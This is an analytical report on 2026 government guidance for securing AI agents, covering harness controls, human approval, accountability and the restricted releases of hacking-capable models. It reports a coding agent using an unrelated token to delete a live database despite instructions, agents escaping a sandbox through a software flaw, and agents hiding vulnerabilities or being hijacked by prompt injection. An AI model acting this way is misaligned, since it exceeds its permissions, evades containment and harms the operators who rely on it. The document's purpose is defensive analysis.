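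In November the Australian Signals Directorate filled the gap about sandboxes with *Securing AI testing environments*, which it describes as a complement to the May guidance. The paper covers tests in which agents have tools, credentials or network access, or in which the tester has reduced the model's safeguards. It advises organisations to use credentials they can quickly revoke and to rehearse an emergency shutdown, and warns them not to rely solely on prompts or on safeguards built into the model.

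### Controls in the harness

If the model's own restraint is unreliable, something else has to restrain it, most obviously the harness, which is the software around the model. When the procurement agent pays an invoice, the LLM only writes a request to pay, and the harness reads the request, finds the right tool and calls it. A developer can therefore write the harness to refuse a payment regardless of what the LLM writes. The harness also controls what goes into the LLM's context, such as the currency converter's reply.

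The Australian Cyber Security Centre first discussed harnesses in July 2026, in an update about using AI to find software flaws. The update defined them as the layer that handles planning, tool use, checks on output and coordination between agents. Its main point was that a good harness with mid-range models can match the results of the most capable models. One of its examples, Microsoft's MDASH, coordinates more than 100 specialised agents to find and prove vulnerabilities. The centre noted that attackers can also use such harnesses.

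A company assessing risk might test a model, judge it too weak to be dangerous and then connect it to a harness that makes it considerably more capable. The May guidance partly covers this by recommending that developers evaluate agents with different tools and levels of autonomy, but it does not discuss the harness as a separate component.

The Australian Signals Directorate presents its September 2026 guidance as an explanation of how the harness influences security, governance and operational risk in agentic systems. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*, which appears to concern the same guidance, reports that the directorate urges controls in the harness. This advice is consistent with David C's view of prompt injection. It also gives operators a clearer priority than the May guidance did, which is to put the limits in software that does not depend on the model's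 judgement.

Most of the May recommendations on access fit this approach. The harness can hold the agent's credentials so that the LLM never sees them, send each request to the central policy service and record what the agent read before it acted. Thinking in terms of the harness helps an organisation decide where to put its controls, though it adds few new ones.

It also raises the question of who is responsible. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, distinguishes the makers of tools and harnesses from those who deploy agents. An operator that buys a model from one company and a harness from another needs to know which company, if either, enforces the limits.

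A harness is still software and can have flaws. OpenAI's agents got out by exploiting a flaw in conventional software, so a strong hacking agent may be able to attack the controls meant to contain it. The agencies' advice to use several overlapping layers therefore still makes sense. If an agent gets past the harness, the payment system should still refuse the request.

### Whether misaligned goals belong in security advice

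A sceptic might say that much of this falls outside a cybersecurity agency's remit. Security agencies deal with attackers, and no attacker is involved when an agent turns off a server's updates. The fault lies in the goal the organisation set or in how a developer trained the model, which researchers usually treat as a question of AI safety. Australia also has an AI Safety Institute. Its first publication, in August 2026, studied the risks that arise when agents from different organisations interact, according to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026).

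The agencies do not answer this objection directly. Their case for treating AI security as part of cybersecurity explains why an agent needs access controls, but not why a security agency should write about deception or over-optimisation.

Their examples make a better argument that separate official advice for hijacked and misaligned agents would be impractical. Disabling security updates leaves a system open to attack, whatever the reason, and an agent that conceals vulnerabilities also leaves its owner exposed. When an agent deletes a firewall log or sends out a confidential file, incident responders will not know at first whether an attacker has hijacked it or it has taken a shortcut of its own. In either case, they have to cut off its access, preserve the evidence and restore what they can.

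The objection is stronger against the agencies' advice on training agents to have better goals, which is less convincing than their advice on containing them. The agencies recommend reward modelling, adversarial examples and interpretability tools, which are supposed to reveal the reasoning behind an agent's decisions. These are active research topics, but the agencies give each about a line and don't say how well they work. A developer able to use these methods probably knows more about them than the guidance covers, and an operator cannot use them on a model it rents.

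Australia has since moved further towards treating the two subjects together. The Australian Signals Directorate has issued an alert, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, which includes advice on mitigation. In September 2026 the directorate's head, Abigail Bradshaw, said that the country had an early warning system for cyber threats but no formal equivalent for AI, and that security agencies needed to work with AI companies to identify risks early, according to Xinhua's *Australia missing early warning system for AI threats* (2026). In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of AI-related cyber risks, including that officials consider deadlines for reporting both misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. The review creates no new duty to report either, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations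 on Cyber Risks* (2026).

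## Low-risk tasks, human approval and accountability

An organisation that cannot fully trust an agent or its controls can limit the damage by giving the agent only tasks in which a mistake would do little harm, and by requiring a person's approval before any action with serious consequences. The allied agencies had applied similar ideas to industrial systems five months before the May 2026 guidance.

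### Oversight and safe failure in industrial systems

CISA and its partners wrote their December 2025 principles on operational technology for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. An error in operational technology can injure people, so the agencies use the word "safety" only for physical safety. They write that humans remain responsible for safety, regardless of the tools involved.

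The agencies treat AI that gives advice differently from AI that controls equipment. If a waterworks uses a model to predict pump failures, its recommendations can go through the plant's usual procedure for approving changes, so an engineer sees them before anyone touches a pump. If the model sets the pump's speed itself, a problem can grow before the operators notice. CISA and its partners therefore advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless there is a human in the loop, meaning a person who must review or approve certain actions before they take effect. For example, the model could hand control to an operator whenever the pressure passes a set threshold or two sensors give conflicting readings.

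The agencies are stricter about LLMs, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. LLMs can hallucinate and may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone. The agencies expect companies to use them mostly in their business networks, perhaps on data from the plant. They prefer that the plant send this data out, so that the AI system never has a permanent connection into the plant's network.

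The agencies also want AI systems to fail without disrupting critical operations. Operators should set performance thresholds below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills needed for manual control, and they recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses.

The 2026 guidance cites these principles only for advice on governance, but the two texts also share other advice. In both, the agencies ask whether an organisation needs AI at all, call for human approval of important actions, and recommend giving AI systems their own identities so that organisations can identify those systems' actions in logs.

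In 2026 the agencies give different advice on failure. They recommend that an agent stop and ask when uncertain, keep working in part when some functions fail, and return to an earlier version if it becomes unpredictable. They do not mention keeping staff able to do the work themselves. A waterworks can go back to its older automation, but an agent that handles correspondence may have replaced only people. The gap is small while agents do only minor tasks, but it will matter more if organisations extend agents' role.

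### The argument for low-risk tasks

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners state their central rule, that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, in a single sentence. Their reasons are scattered through the guidance. Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Agents may behave in ways nobody expects.
2. Current tests cannot reliably show in advance when they will.
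3. The more an agent can reach, the more harm its unexpected behaviour can do.
4. Until testing improves, organisations should therefore give agents only tasks in which a mistake would do little harm.

The experiments and incidents described earlier support the claim that agents can behave unexpectedly. The agencies also explain that an agent can respond differently to identical prompts, because an LLM's output is partly random and the surrounding information changes. An organisation that has watched its agent process a hundred invoices correctly has decent evidence that it will process the next one correctly, but no guarantee. Employees and ordinary software also behave unexpectedly, and organisations trust both with sensitive work, so unpredictability justifies a special rule for agents only if it is unusually hard to measure.

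The agencies write that existing evaluations can give different results after minor changes of wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". This is a problem for their own advice that operators use continuous evaluation to decide when to give an agent more scope. Six months of sorting support tickets well does not show how an agent would handle refunds. The best answer is probably to make each extension of scope small and easy to reverse, so that the organisation can learn from a failure without much harm.

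The link between access and harm is the strongest of the three premises. But an agent with wide access can do serious damage even if its task is trivial, so the low-risk rule depends on the agencies' other advice never to grant broad or unrestricted access.

Even with all three premises, the conclusion does not strictly follow, because an organisation could instead give an agent sensitive work and have a person approve every important step. The agencies recommend human approval as well as the low-risk rule, so they presumably do not think approval is enough alone. The argument also leaves out what organisations lose by not using agents. The agencies mostly describe the benefits as efficiency, which an organisation can forgo for a while, but in some fields delaying their use could be dangerous.

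The agencies do not define "low-risk". Their most useful advice on this is to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. It is also not entirely clear whether the rule is a limit or a starting point. In the introduction, the agencies say organisations should "only" use agents for such tasks, but in the conclusion they describe "beginning with" them. The guidance also contains rules for high-stakes actions, which would have little purpose if agents never took any. Crowell & Moring read the advice as a starting point. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) combines both ideas in its announcement, telling organisations to deploy agents incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks. The best reading is that the rule is a limit for now, which the agencies expect to relax as security practices and tests mature.

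In its August notice about the gym-booking agent, the Australian Signals Directorate extended the rule to individuals, telling them to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

### Who decides when to ask

Under the 2026 guidance, the people who design or operate a system, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval. This is sensible, because an agent left to decide would not request approval for a deletion it had wrongly classified as harmless.

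The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say a person should approve any high-impact action, and any action where a mistake could do serious damage, before an agent takes it. Their examples are resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records.

The advice that agents stop and ask when uncertain works only if the agent detects its own uncertainty. It is a useful extra precaution, but it cannot replace a fixed list of actions that always need approval.

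### The deleted production database

Crowell & Moring illustrates the danger with an agent that deleted a company's live production data while trying to fix a problem, despite instructions not to guess or run destructive commands. The firm does not name the company, but the details match an incident on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses.

PocketOS's founder, Crane, gave a detailed account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing changes. It ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, a digital key, that would let it do this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS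 had created the token to manage web domains, but the token could also be used to delete the company's data at Railway, its cloud provider. The volume turned out to hold the live database, and a single command deleted the database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS first had to rely on a three-month-old backup. Railway kept separate disaster backups and recovered the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

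When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This is weak evidence of what went wrong inside the model, because an LLM can invent reasons after the fact. It is much clearer why the written rules failed. They prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but relied on the agent to recognise such commands and not run them. The agencies' rule would not have left that decision to the agent. Crane drew the same lesson, writing that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing", a week before the agencies published their guidance.

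A software checkpoint could have stopped the deletion if it was in the right place. One inside Cursor would have needed to recognise that a command to an outside service was a deletion. Railway was better placed because the command had to go through its programming interface, which other software uses to give it instructions. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Abdelwahab explained that the interface carried out deletions immediately, while people using the dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds.

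Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface. This makes deletion reversible instead of requiring approval for it, which is convenient for customers whose scripts routinely delete things. The guidance also recommends reversibility, but a delay would not help if an agent sent confidential data to a stranger.

The low-risk rule would probably have made no difference, because most managers would call routine work in a staging environment low-risk. The danger was that the agent had access to a token with far more power than its task required. Crane complained that Railway offered no way to restrict what a token could do. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. Whichever account is right, least privilege would have addressed the problem directly.

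### Several agents and one wrong payment

The agencies use the term "accountability risks" for the difficulty of finding out what caused an agent's action and who should answer for it. In their example, several agents work together to approve a payment or update a record. One plans the work, another retrieves information and a third carries out the action, and the result is wrong.

In a hypothetical case, the planning agent decides to pay an invoice. The retrieval agent looks up the supplier but returns the bank details of a different company with a similar name, and the third agent sends the payment there. The agents' logs show a sensible plan, a successful search and a payment to the account provided, and none records an error. An investigator could blame the retrieval agent for choosing the wrong company, the planner for giving it a name without a supplier number, or the designer who put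 no check between the agents.

Practical problems make the investigation harder. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that long chains of reasoning produce very large logs with much repetition. Tools may act outside the part of the system the organisation monitors. Agents may also start further tasks or create sub-agents that the operator cannot see. Running the same request again may not reproduce the mistake, because agents' behaviour varies so much.

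The agencies recommend recording all exchanges between agents in a single audit log, presenting tool results in a form people can read, and showing where important information in answers came from. With these measures, the investigator could trace the account number back to the retrieval agent's search. The agencies also suggest using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against the system's own logs, since an agent's description of its work may be wrong.

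Better logs would show what happened but not who is responsible. At PocketOS nobody disputed which command had deleted the database. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, while Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, described a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions, Leib reports. The agencies want organisations to define legal accountability and ownership of risks in their policies beforehand. This is probably their most useful advice on accountability, because it still works when the logs are incomplete. However, a company's internal policy cannot bind its suppliers, so the company would need similar terms in its contracts with them. CISA and its partners had already told operators of industrial systems to agree on responsibilities with the makers and suppliers of their AI.

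### Agents already in sensitive work

The guidance opens by stating that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence. For organisations in these sectors, a rule confining agents to low-risk tasks may have come too late. Some of their agents presumably comply already, since an agent at a power company may only be arranging meetings. But the agencies do not say what to do about an agent that is already doing sensitive work. They come closest when they advise reducing an agent's autonomy and access after failures, which would mean waiting for something to go wrong. Read strictly, the low-risk rule requires the organisation to take the agent off that work now.

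### Whether people can keep up

Human oversight may also be too slow. The agencies acknowledge that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and NCSC-UK repeated the point in its summary, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The PocketOS agent acted within nine seconds, so a person watching it could have done little to intervene.

This is a serious problem for monitoring but less of one for approval, because an agent at a checkpoint has to wait until somebody answers. Approval is difficult when there are many requests. A reviewer who receives 200 a day may start accepting them without reading them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, from May 2026, lists "oversight fatigue" among the risks of using AI. The joint guidance does not mention it, though asking for approval only where mistakes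 would be serious should limit the number of requests.

NCSC-UK is stricter. DIGIT quotes it as saying that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain what it does. Taken literally, that would rule out many agents, since the joint guidance describes their decision-making as often opaque. Containment is the most realistic of the three tests.

### Agents in cyber defence

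The low-risk rule is hardest to apply to cybersecurity. In *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, the Australian Signals Directorate argues that attackers are using AI to find and exploit flaws faster, which leaves defenders less time to respond. It wants defenders to use AI to sort alerts, find weaknesses and carry out several response plans at once "at machine speed". In their June appeal, the heads of the Five Eyes agencies also urged organisations to use AI in defence.

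Defensive work is often sensitive and sometimes high-risk. In one of the directorate's scenarios, a model with "relatively broad permissions" studies an organisation's system architecture, user identities and known vulnerabilities to work out how several small weaknesses could combine into a serious attack. The results would be very valuable to an attacker, and the scenario is hard to reconcile with the joint guidance's warning against broad access to sensitive data. The directorate may see less danger in a model that only analyses information than in an agent that acts on it, but it does not say so.

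The guidance mainly sorts individual actions rather than whole tasks. An AI system may act alone if the action is narrowly defined, approved in advance and reversible. A person must approve actions that have a high impact or change the state of a system. For example, if an agent detects malware on a laptop overnight, it could disconnect the laptop from the network under a rule the security team had already approved, but it would have to wait for a person's approval before wiping the laptop. Disconnecting the laptop also changes the system's state, so the guidance is consistent only if approval in advance counts as human approval.

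This is a better rule for defenders than a general limit to low-risk tasks, because people make the decision before the incident, when they have time to think, and the agent can still respond within seconds. However, an attacker who learned the rule could fake alerts to make the agent disconnect much of the office.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) returned to the subject on 24 July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It still encouraged organisations to adopt AI, and said agentic AI could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. It advised organisations to begin with "lower-risk" uses and increase autonomy only as their confidence and assurance methods mature. The joint guidance calls this approach graduated autonomy.

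Staged autonomy is a reasonable reply to the objection that the low-risk rule would deny defenders a tool their attackers already have. However, the directorate does not say how much confidence is needed before systems are given more autonomy, and the weaknesses of current tests make that hard to judge. A defender under attack may also have to decide before the evidence is available.

### The Australian and Canadian wording

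Editions of the joint guidance differ slightly in how they recommend caution. In the Australian text, the agencies tell organisations to adopt agentic AI "with security in mind" and to assess how they use it. In the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's web edition, issued in July, they recommend adopting it "cautiously by carefully assessing its use". The low-risk rule that follows has the same wording in both.

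The evidence suggests that Australia did not soften its text after publication. A post on the Privacy Guides forum was already quoting the Australian Signals Directorate text with the words "with security in mind" on 5 May, four days after the release. NCSC-UK's summary, as republished by New Business, uses the same phrase in a heading. Canada's announcement simply referred readers to the joint text.

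The Canadian page was last modified on 10 September, according to its data, which do not show what changed, so "cautiously" could date from July or September. Canada also edited the text in other places. For example, it describes agents as relying on an LLM, where the Australian text has "an AI model, such as an LLM". An editor probably chose "cautiously" to improve an awkward sentence. It makes little practical difference, because the title already calls for "careful adoption".

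### Whether the agencies told organisations to slow down

Several news reports presented the guidance as a call for delay. Reinhardt summed up the advice as "slow down" in *Five Eyes intel agencies publish first joint agentic AI security guide*. PulseAugur's *Five Eyes agencies caution against rapid agentic AI adoption due to risks*, an AI-written summary of a report in The Register, describes a "slow, careful approach". The headline of Doyle (2026), *NCSC warns organisations not to rush into agentic AI*, is fair because the article was partly about NCSC-UK's blog post, which told organisations to learn to walk first.

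The agencies recommend introducing agents in phases and putting resilience ahead of efficiency. An organisation that follows this advice will usually move more slowly, but the joint text contains no instruction to slow down and no timetable, and most of its limits concern what an agent may do and access. MeriTalk's *CISA Offers Guide for Careful Agentic AI Adoption* describes the guidance more accurately than "slow down" does, as a "measured, security-first approach" that starts with limited uses. For sensitive work, "slow down" is too mild a summary, because the agencies advise against using agents at all until security practices and tests improve.

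## The AI systems released to selected users in April 2026

The six agencies' advice on low-risk tasks and human approval is meant to protect organisations from the AI agents they run themselves. In April 2026, the month before the guidance came out, several of the agencies also warned about attackers using AI against ordinary software. Anthropic and OpenAI had each just released a model with strong hacking abilities to selected users only.

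### Two meanings of AI security

"AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from attackers and from their own misbehaviour, or protecting everything else from attackers who use AI. A hospital with an appointment-booking agent does the first when it stops the agent from following a hidden instruction to email out patient records. It does the second when it patches an old web server before a criminal's AI model finds the flaw, which it would have to do even if it used no AI itself.

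The May 2026 guidance is mainly about protecting AI systems, whereas the April releases raised fears about attackers using AI. Many of the same measures help with both. For example, dividing a network into segments slows down a hijacked agent as well as an intruder who uses AI. But an organisation worried about its own agents will first check their permissions, while one worried about AI-assisted attackers will first check which of its systems face the internet and how quickly it installs patches.

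The two problems combine when the AI system under attack is itself good at hacking. Someone who hijacks the hospital's booking agent gets access to calendars and some patient details, but someone who hijacks an agent that searches the hospital's network for flaws gets a tool that can find a way through the network, along with the access the hospital has already given it. Prompt injection is a realistic way to hijack such an agent, because it reads code and web pages that strangers wrote. In its July notice after the Hugging Face break-in, the Australian Cyber Security Centre asked organisations that use agents for defence to give those agents only the minimum permissions and to monitor their decisions and use of tools.

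They also overlap in the security of the model itself, because a developer that reserves a dangerous model for trusted users has to keep everyone else out. In April, Bloomberg reported that members of a private group on the chat service Discord had gained access to Anthropic's model, according to CSO Online's *CISA last in line for access to Anthropic Mythos* (2026). Bloomberg's report relied on one unnamed member of the group. If it was right, a failure to protect an AI system had given strangers a tool for attacking other systems. The May guidance leaves out advice on protecting model weights, which a developer in Anthropic's position would need.

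### Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and a programme that gave the model to organisations responsible for widely used software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had also written exploits, which are programs or methods that use a flaw to make software do something it should not allow.

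One of the flaws was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security. An attacker could use it to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, the model combined several flaws so that someone with an ordinary user account could take complete control of the machine. The maintainers of all three projects had released fixes by the time Anthropic described the flaws.

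Anthropic named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Press reports often put the total at about 40, but it was above 50 by Anthropic's account.

The partners were to use the model for defensive work, such as searching their own and open-source code for flaws or penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced. Anthropic asked partners to share what they learned as far as they could, and promised a public report within 90 days.

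Anthropic gave two main reasons for restricting Mythos Preview. It believed that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws, and that other developers, perhaps including some less committed to safety, would soon have models with similar abilities. Early access would let defenders fix flaws before attackers had such models. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to offer models of its class widely once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It intended to test new safeguards on a less risky model first.

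A head start helps defenders only if they fix the flaws they find, and only until attackers have comparable models. Anthropic had a commercial interest in people believing its model was exceptionally powerful, so independent tests were important.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber

A week later, on 14 April, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model GPT-5.4 with further training for security work. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it would refuse fewer legitimate requests from security professionals. Safeguards on an ordinary model can block such requests because a request to find the weakness in a program looks much the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. GPT-5.4-Cyber could also help with reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code.

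OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme it had started in February and was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, who had to verify their identity. Most of them would get existing models with safeguards that interrupted security work less often. Only customers in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, and OpenAI began with security vendors, organisations and researchers it had vetted. It warned that it might restrict use where it could not see what customers were doing, such as in accounts whose requests it does not record.

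Anthropic had chosen its partners for the importance of their software. OpenAI thought it neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wanted to base access on objective checks of identity and use, which it hoped to automate over time. The practical difference was small in April, since OpenAI also started with a limited group, but its approach gave small security firms unknown to both companies a better chance of getting access.

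### Whether the models were "built for cybersecurity work"

That phrase fits GPT-5.4-Cyber fairly well, because OpenAI made it by training a general model specifically for security tasks. It does not fit Mythos Preview, which Anthropic calls "general-purpose". Anthropic attributes the model's hacking abilities to its skill at coding and reasoning.

How long restrictions can work depends on whether strong hacking ability comes only from special training or also comes with better coding. Developers could leave out the special training, but an ability that comes with better coding will appear in general models that companies want to sell to everyone. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a general model from late April, supports the link to better coding because it did as well as the first tested version of Mythos Preview on a demanding simulated attack.

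Anthropic withheld its whole model from the public, while OpenAI withheld only the version with fewer refusals and kept the standard GPT-5.4 widely available with its safeguards. OpenAI had already rated the standard model's hacking ability as "high" under its own risk framework, but judged the safeguards good enough for broad use. OpenAI's restriction, unlike Anthropic's, therefore depended on the standard model continuing to refuse attackers.

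### The simulated 32-step attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview before release. It published the results on 13 April, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes exercises in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 percent of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

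These exercises test one skill at a time, but someone attacking a company has to combine many. AISI therefore built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". The model begins with access to the network and an instruction to attack it. It then has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours. Each model could process up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

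Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. A second AISI post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reported better results for a newer version of the model. Shah (2026) dates that post to 13 May in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The AISI post also includes results for a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves operational technology.

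| Model | Full completions of "The Last Ones" | Average steps out of 32 | Full completions of "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | 22 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | No figure in the text | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | No figure in the text | None |

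The difference between versions explains some of the conflicting figures in the press. According to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Anthropic's partners had been using the newer version since 7 April. The 3 in 10 result widely quoted in April therefore came from a weaker model than the one already in use.

With only ten attempts, the increase from three successes to six could be chance, because three in ten is statistically compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent. The newer version's success on "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, makes a real improvement more likely. Neither post has a result for GPT-5.4-Cyber, so these tests do not show how OpenAI's restricted model compares with Anthropic's.

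The simulation was also easier than a real attack. The network had no staff defending it and lacked security tools that companies often have. The model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. It also started inside the network, so it did not have to break in. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

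However, the token limit may have lowered the models' results. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more. A well-funded attacker could run a longer attempt.

### How large the advance was

AISI also tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that the length models could manage with 80 percent reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI could not tell whether progress had permanently sped up. Its suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the suite was too easy to show the model's limits.

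The evidence for a leap in ability is stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 organisations using Mythos Preview, publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But these organisations had also begun spending much more on the search, helped by Anthropic's credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw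 no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

Epoch AI nonetheless rejects the view that the concern was just hype. Because Mythos Preview can build a working exploit, it can often prove that a suspected flaw is real, which saves human reviewers a lot of time and would save attackers time too.

### What the agencies said before 1 May

The first Australian statement, on 9 April, cited an NCSC-UK post about frontier models. The post was probably the one announced in AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which the two British bodies wrote together. It describes how defenders could use AI to strengthen systems, detect attacks and respond to them.

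The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published "Frontier models and their impact on cyber security" on 9 April, two days after Anthropic's announcement. ASD (2026) called the developments "not unexpected" and pointed out that OpenAI had warned in December 2025 about the risks of its coming models. It advised organisations to disconnect systems that do not need to be online, install patches every day and use AI to check their own code, but gave no advice on securing agents.

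On 15 April, the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told business leaders in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* that AI models were becoming capable of work that had previously needed a small number of highly skilled criminals. The government still recommended the same steps as for traditional attacks, according to the industry association techUK. These included signing up for NCSC-UK's free warning service and obtaining a government-backed certificate for basic security measures.

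New Zealand's centre followed on 23 April with questions for senior leaders, such as whether their organisation could cope with more frequent patching. NCSC-NZ's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) calls Mythos Preview "an agentic model" because it can complete a series of tasks by itself. Strictly speaking, a model needs a harness to act, but the description is a useful reminder that attackers can use the same kind of system as the organisations the May guidance addresses.

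The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Frontier artificial intelligence* treats frontier models as both a threat and a tool for defence. The centre tells operators of critical infrastructure to prepare for long periods without outside connections, in case attacks outpace the release of patches. The publication has no clear release date. OSFI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin from Canada's banking regulator, lists it as an April publication, and it presumably came out after 7 April because it discusses Mythos.

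The Canadian centre and OSFI also briefly addressed agentic AI, the subject of the May guidance, in texts that are otherwise about outside attackers. The centre recommended zero trust for every "non-human identity", including AI agents, and OSFI suggested that banks limit what AI can do without a person involved.

ASD's second statement is dated 30 April, the day before the joint guidance. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyber Security Centre published updated guidance on frontier models' impact* gives the same date, though a later notice from the Australian Cyber Security Centre gives 8 May. In the statement, ASD (2026) reported that Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos in a single version of the Firefox browser, none of them a new type of flaw. It also warned that researchers had reproduced many of the model's techniques with cheap models that anyone can download, so defenders could no longer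 assume that attackers were many months behind.

AISI's first test reassured ASD somewhat, probably more than it should have. ASD wrote that the model had often failed to progress in more complex environments, particularly between ordinary IT and operational technology, and that existing defences still worked when organisations used them properly. AISI had been more cautious about the "Cooling Tower" simulation. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the result was weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment. Two weeks after ASD's statement, AISI reported that the newer version had completed the whole simulation.

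Neither CISA nor NSA appears to have published a comparable statement before 1 May. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April, citing two sources, that NSA was using Mythos Preview even though the Pentagon, which oversees NSA, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Two days later Axios reported that CISA had no access to it, although Anthropic said it had briefed the agency on what the model could do. NSA did not respond to the reports and CISA declined to comment. CISA thus seems to have known about the model only from others when it co-authored the agent guidance.

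### Access and abilities since April

OpenAI updated its restricted model within weeks, and on 7 May it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to a limited group, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported in June that Anthropic planned to extend Mythos to 150 organisations in 15 countries. That month Anthropic also released Claude Mythos 5, which was modestly better at hacking. According to Epoch AI, it succeeded in 36.7 percent of runs on a benchmark that requires carrying out attacks from start to finish, against 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview. In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), dated 22 June, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies wrote of a timeline of months.

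On 6 October Anthropic opened a larger programme that security teams can apply to join. It has three levels of access, all of which include Anthropic's most capable models, such as Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, with fewer of the filters that block requests related to hacking. Anthropic is moving its original partners into one of these levels. The new programme is much closer to the system OpenAI described in April, in which applicants prove who they are and the developer adjusts the safeguards to suit them.

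## Whether the April releases prompted the guidance

The six agencies published their guidance on agents 24 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the evidence is against the idea that the model prompted the guidance, although the April releases may have affected the publication date. In a commentary on the guidance, Corsummit (2026) called the timing "notable" because the model had just become the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Corsummit did not claim that the model led the agencies to publish, but a reader could easily infer it.

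### Coming after, hastening and causing

Suppose a town council publishes a flood plan a month after a storm. If nobody on the council had thought about floods before, the storm caused the plan. If a draft was nearly ready and the council released it early, the storm only hastened it. If the council had always meant to publish that month, the plan just happened to follow the storm.

For the April releases to have caused the guidance, four things would have to be true:

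1. The releases came before the guidance.
2. The agencies knew about them in time to act.
3. The agencies could write and approve the guidance in the time left.
4. The guidance responds to what the releases revealed.

Even if the agencies started the document long before April, they could have brought its release forward because AI security was suddenly in the news. This would mean they had originally planned a later date.

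| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
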